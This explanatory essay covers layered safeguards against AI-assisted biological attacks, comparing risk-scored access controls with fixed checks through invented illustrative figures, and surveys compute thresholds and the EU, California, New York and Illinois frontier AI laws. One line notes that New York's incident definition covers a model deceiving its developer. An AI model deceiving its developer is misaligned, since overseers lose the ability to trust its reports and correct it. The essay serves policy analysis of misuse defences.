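Suppose an employee of a small vaccine company plans to cause an epidemic and asks a developer for a version of its model that answers advanced questions about viruses. The developer's system gives the applicant a low risk score because the employer is genuine, the account is old and its past requests are ordinary.

Before the request arrived, the developer had tested the model, found that it could give dangerous help, and restricted the full version. This part of the protection stays in place whatever the score is.

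The applicant then has to prove their identity, as everyone does. This stops people with false papers but not an employee with real ones, although some attackers will give up when they have to use their own names. Next, the developer approves the request based on the score. The score also determines how closely staff review the account, so they treat this one as routine. Two remaining checks don't depend on the score. The model refuses the most dangerous requests from all customers, even approved ones, and a DNA supplier screens whatever the applicant orders.

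With invented figures for how often each check stops an attacker who has got that far, the effect of the error is:

| Check | Type | Stops the attacker if the score is right | Stops the attacker if the score is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Fixed | 30% | 30% |
| Decision on access | Risk-based | 90% | 0% |
| Refusal of the worst requests | Fixed | 50% | 50% |
| Review of the account | Risk-based, with random checks on everyone | 60% | 10% |
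| Screening of DNA orders | Fixed | 70% | 70% |
| **Attacker gets past every check** | | **0.4%** | **9%** |

An attacker with the wrong score is more than 20 times as likely to succeed as one with the right score, but the fixed rules and random checks still stop about nine in ten attackers with the wrong score. If the developer had only the controls that depend on the score, it would stop 96 per cent of attackers with the right score and none with the wrong one.

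The 9 per cent figure holds only if the checks fail independently. Suppose the DNA supplier saves money by skipping its own screening and accepting the developer's approval as proof that a customer is legitimate. An attacker whom the developer approves by mistake then gets past the supplier too, and the attacker's chance of success rises from 9 to 32 per cent. The supplier is a separate layer only if it examines the order itself.

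Incident reporting may come too late to stop this attack. But if a reviewer notices something and the developer closes the account, a report could stop the same person from starting again elsewhere with another low score.

### Specific rules and general principles

The word "rule" has a second meaning in debates about AI regulation. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, use it for a requirement that is specific, whether or not it applies to every case, and contrast it with a general principle. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule in their sense, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. They point out that both are compatible with risk-based regulation, so there are four combinations:

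| | The same for every case | Stricter where the risk is higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific** | A motorway speed limit | Biosafety levels for laboratories |
| **General** | British financial firms must treat customers fairly | Banks must watch riskier customers more closely |

The biosafety levels show that a risk-based system can be very specific. American guidance sets out measures for each level, including where a laboratory should put its handwashing sinks. Anthropic's first policy used safety levels modelled on this system.

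Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin mostly with general principles for frontier AI, supervise closely how developers follow them, and make the requirements more specific as knowledge improves. Specific rules are cheaper to enforce and tell companies exactly what to do. But regulators can't write them until they know what good practice is, and companies may follow the wording while defeating the purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed emissions tests but polluted far more on the road.

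A combined approach would keep duties to monitor misuse especially general, because the best monitoring techniques keep changing. For example, a regulator could require a developer to catch nine out of ten undercover testers and let the developer choose how.

Schuett and colleagues' advice depends on several assumptions, including that developers know more about safety practices than regulators do, that regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate, and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. If a regulator lacks the staff to supervise, companies with those incentives will judge their own compliance with a general principle. Schuett and colleagues accept that more specific rules may be better if their assumptions are wrong, and that some requirements could be specific from the start. Identity checks are a good candidate, since banks have used them for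 decades.

### When a proxy stops tracking the danger

A specific rule needs a boundary that people can check, and laws on frontier AI mostly use the amount of computation that went into training a model. New York's law applies above 10²⁶ operations. Egan and Heim liked this measure because cloud companies already bill customers for the hours they use each chip, and can convert those hours into operations. If a customer rents 50,000 chips that each average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, training reaches 10²⁶ operations in

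$$\frac{10^{26}}{50{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds}$$

or about 58 days. The company can work this out without reading the customer's data.

Computation is only a proxy for capability, and better training methods weaken the connection. Suppose the computation needed to reach a certain capability falls by two-thirds each year. A dangerous model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a law that kept its original computation limit would no longer cover it. A specialised biology model might never have come near the limit. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would bring more ordinary products above it.

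Developers can also change how they use computation. New York's law closes one gap by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. It doesn't count the computation a model uses while answering, although models often do better on hard problems when given more time.

Egan and Heim wanted the government to reassess the computation threshold regularly. They also wanted cloud companies to cooperate, because if a customer split a training run equally between two of them, each company would see only half the computation. Koessler and colleagues suggested using computation only as a first filter. A regulator could do that and also cover any model that does well on a dangerous-capability test, however little computation was used to train it.

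Revenue is an even weaker proxy for risk. New York reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold protects small companies from costs they can't afford, but a start-up with rich investors and few customers could train an equally dangerous model and escape most of the duties.

The list of sequences that a DNA supplier checks orders against is also a proxy, and AI may make it less reliable by helping people design harmful sequences that don't resemble any on the list. Suppliers would then need ways to predict what a sequence does, as well as checking for matches.

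### What the law required in December 2026

Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, finds no agreed definition of "risk-based". The EU's AI Act, often described as risk-based, bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk. Lawmakers judge the risk when they put a use such as hiring in the high-risk class. Much the same duties then apply to every product in that class, so companies face something close to a fixed rule.

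The Act's duties for general-purpose models are separate from these classes. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act fixes this threshold and the list of duties, but how much a developer must do depends on its own risk assessment, and the code of practice lets it define the level of risk it will accept.

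Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main fixed duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties in force since August 2025 | Evaluate models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days |
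| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar publications, report incidents within 72 hours, register with the state |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California's, with independent audits of compliance |

The dates and deadlines for California and Illinois come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) reports that Californian developers must send catastrophic risk assessments to the state's emergency services office. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law's whistleblower protections. An analysis for the California Legislature called the bill "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency to make developers safer.

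The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) also has fixed procedures, but leaves most of the substance to developers. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its security for unreleased weights, along with the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it has chosen. If it breaks its own framework, the state can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer that promises little is therefore less likely to break the law than one that promises a lot. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, the first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

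The New York law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It attaches no number to "material", so the developer decides how likely the harm must be to count. The definition addresses the problem of baselines by leaving out information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than another general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by showing that a rival's model gives the same ones.

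The duty to report incidents has a serious gap for misuse. A "critical safety incident" requires actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights, except when a model deceives its developer. A developer that catches a user who is close to getting help with a weapon doesn't have to tell the state. Reports of attempted misuse would be far more common than reports of catastrophes, so they could reveal weaknesses earlier. De Mello Barreto argues for collecting such information, including failed attempts and suspicious patterns.

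New York has been preparing to enforce its law. It opened its registration portal on 10 November (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026), and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). The federal government could still override the state laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that its main attempts so far, such as an executive order, have not been statutes. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws.

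The laws of the EU, California and New York cover testing and incident reporting, and briefly address security. None of them requires AI developers to identify their customers or DNA suppliers to screen their orders. In the example of the vaccine company employee, those two checks together stopped 79 per cent of attackers, whatever their score.

### Physical supplies or access to models?

Ben_N would put most of the effort into physical supplies and technical safeguards, and would broadly restrict access to models only as a last resort. The strongest reason is that screening DNA orders works the same way whether the attacker used a closed model, an open one or a textbook. It also avoids restricting millions of harmless users.

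Controls on supplies only work if the attacker still needs something visible that takes time to obtain. Ben_N accepts that they would fail if the route to a catastrophe became cheap, quick and easy to hide, but thinks this unlikely for the biological attacks that are plausible soon. They also do little for cybersecurity, because a hacker doesn't have to order anything a supplier could screen. Ben_N doubts that cyberattacks alone could be truly catastrophic. Anyone who disagrees has more reason to restrict access to the models themselves.

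Rules and risk-based controls can be used together, since each can protect against the other's failures. In the example, a DNA supplier that missed half as many dangerous orders would halve the attacker's chance of success, whether or not the developer's score was right. Screening is therefore a sensible use of additional spending on biological risk, provided few suppliers skip it.

### Privacy and exclusion

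Monitoring reduces privacy, and the loss grows with the number of people monitored. De Mello Barreto compares it with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes banks keep records of customers and transactions. The US Supreme Court upheld the act in 1974, partly because the government needed legal process to see the records. But a conversation with an AI system can reveal much more than a bank statement, and in 2018 the court gave stronger protection to location data from mobile phones. De Mello Barreto therefore thinks blanket monitoring of AI users might be unconstitutional.

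The other law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to look for it. Courts have accepted this because the companies remain free not to search. But a company can avoid having to report by choosing not to search, or by designing its service so that it can't search. An AI developer could do the same by running models on users' own devices.

De Mello Barreto suggests limits that would make a monitoring duty easier to accept. Automated systems would scan only for a defined set of catastrophic dangers, companies would delete records after a fixed time, and police couldn't use those records to pursue other offences. The last limit matters most for public trust, because a system built to find people planning mass murder will come across many more people who have committed minor crimes.

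Identity checks and risk scores also exclude honest people. In the example, an honest researcher whom the system wrongly scored as high-risk would face a 90 per cent chance of refusal. This error is most likely to affect people at new laboratories, in poorer countries or without an employer, because they have less evidence of good character. Tiered access therefore needs a way to appeal to a person who can consider other evidence, but appeals cost money and give attackers another chance to deceive someone.

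Even more people can lose access when a developer can't identify its users. Anthropic cut off everyone under the US government's order on Claude Fable 5. Ben_N says this was because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. If a developer can verify its customers, it can restrict just a few of them.

### Power and open weights

Limits on access also affect who holds power. If a developer keeps its best model from the public but uses it internally, outsiders have less chance to study it and less time to prepare for similar models. Ben_N argues that a developer that considers a model too dangerous for the public should also ask whether it is too dangerous for its own staff. New York's law provides limited oversight of internal use by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of the risks, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot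 see them.

Early access for defenders has a similar problem, because someone has to choose the defenders. The obvious candidates are large companies and government laboratories, which are already powerful. Ben_N acknowledges that they also employ insiders who could misuse the access.

Publishing a model's weights is the simplest way to spread access, but it is also the hardest case for any layered design. In the example, an attacker who downloaded the model would face only DNA order screening and would have a 30 per cent chance of getting past it. That is more than three times the attacker's chance of success with a closed model that had been given the wrong score.

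A developer can't take back published weights, so any control on the model has to come before publication. Ben_N suggests that restrictions should become stricter as a release becomes harder to reverse, so that publishing weights would require stronger evidence of safety than offering the same model through a monitored service. A regulator could make this a fixed rule by forbidding developers to publish the weights of any model above a certain capability level. The rule would require good capability tests, but no information about individual users. It would hurt every researcher and small company that relies on open models, and everyone who worries about a few companies controlling the best AI.

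Supporters of open models can argue that this is too much to give up for a danger nobody has measured. But open weights may spread power less than they hope. Ben_N points out that running a very capable model at a useful scale takes a great deal of computing power, which few organisations can afford. If so, publishing the weights mostly helps those who can pay for the chips. Cloud companies could also help limit misuse, because some attackers would have to rent computing power from them. Egan and Heim designed their identity checks for training, but noted that governments might one day oversee the computing power used to run models as well. Such checks would not stop an attacker from running a small enough model on their own computer.
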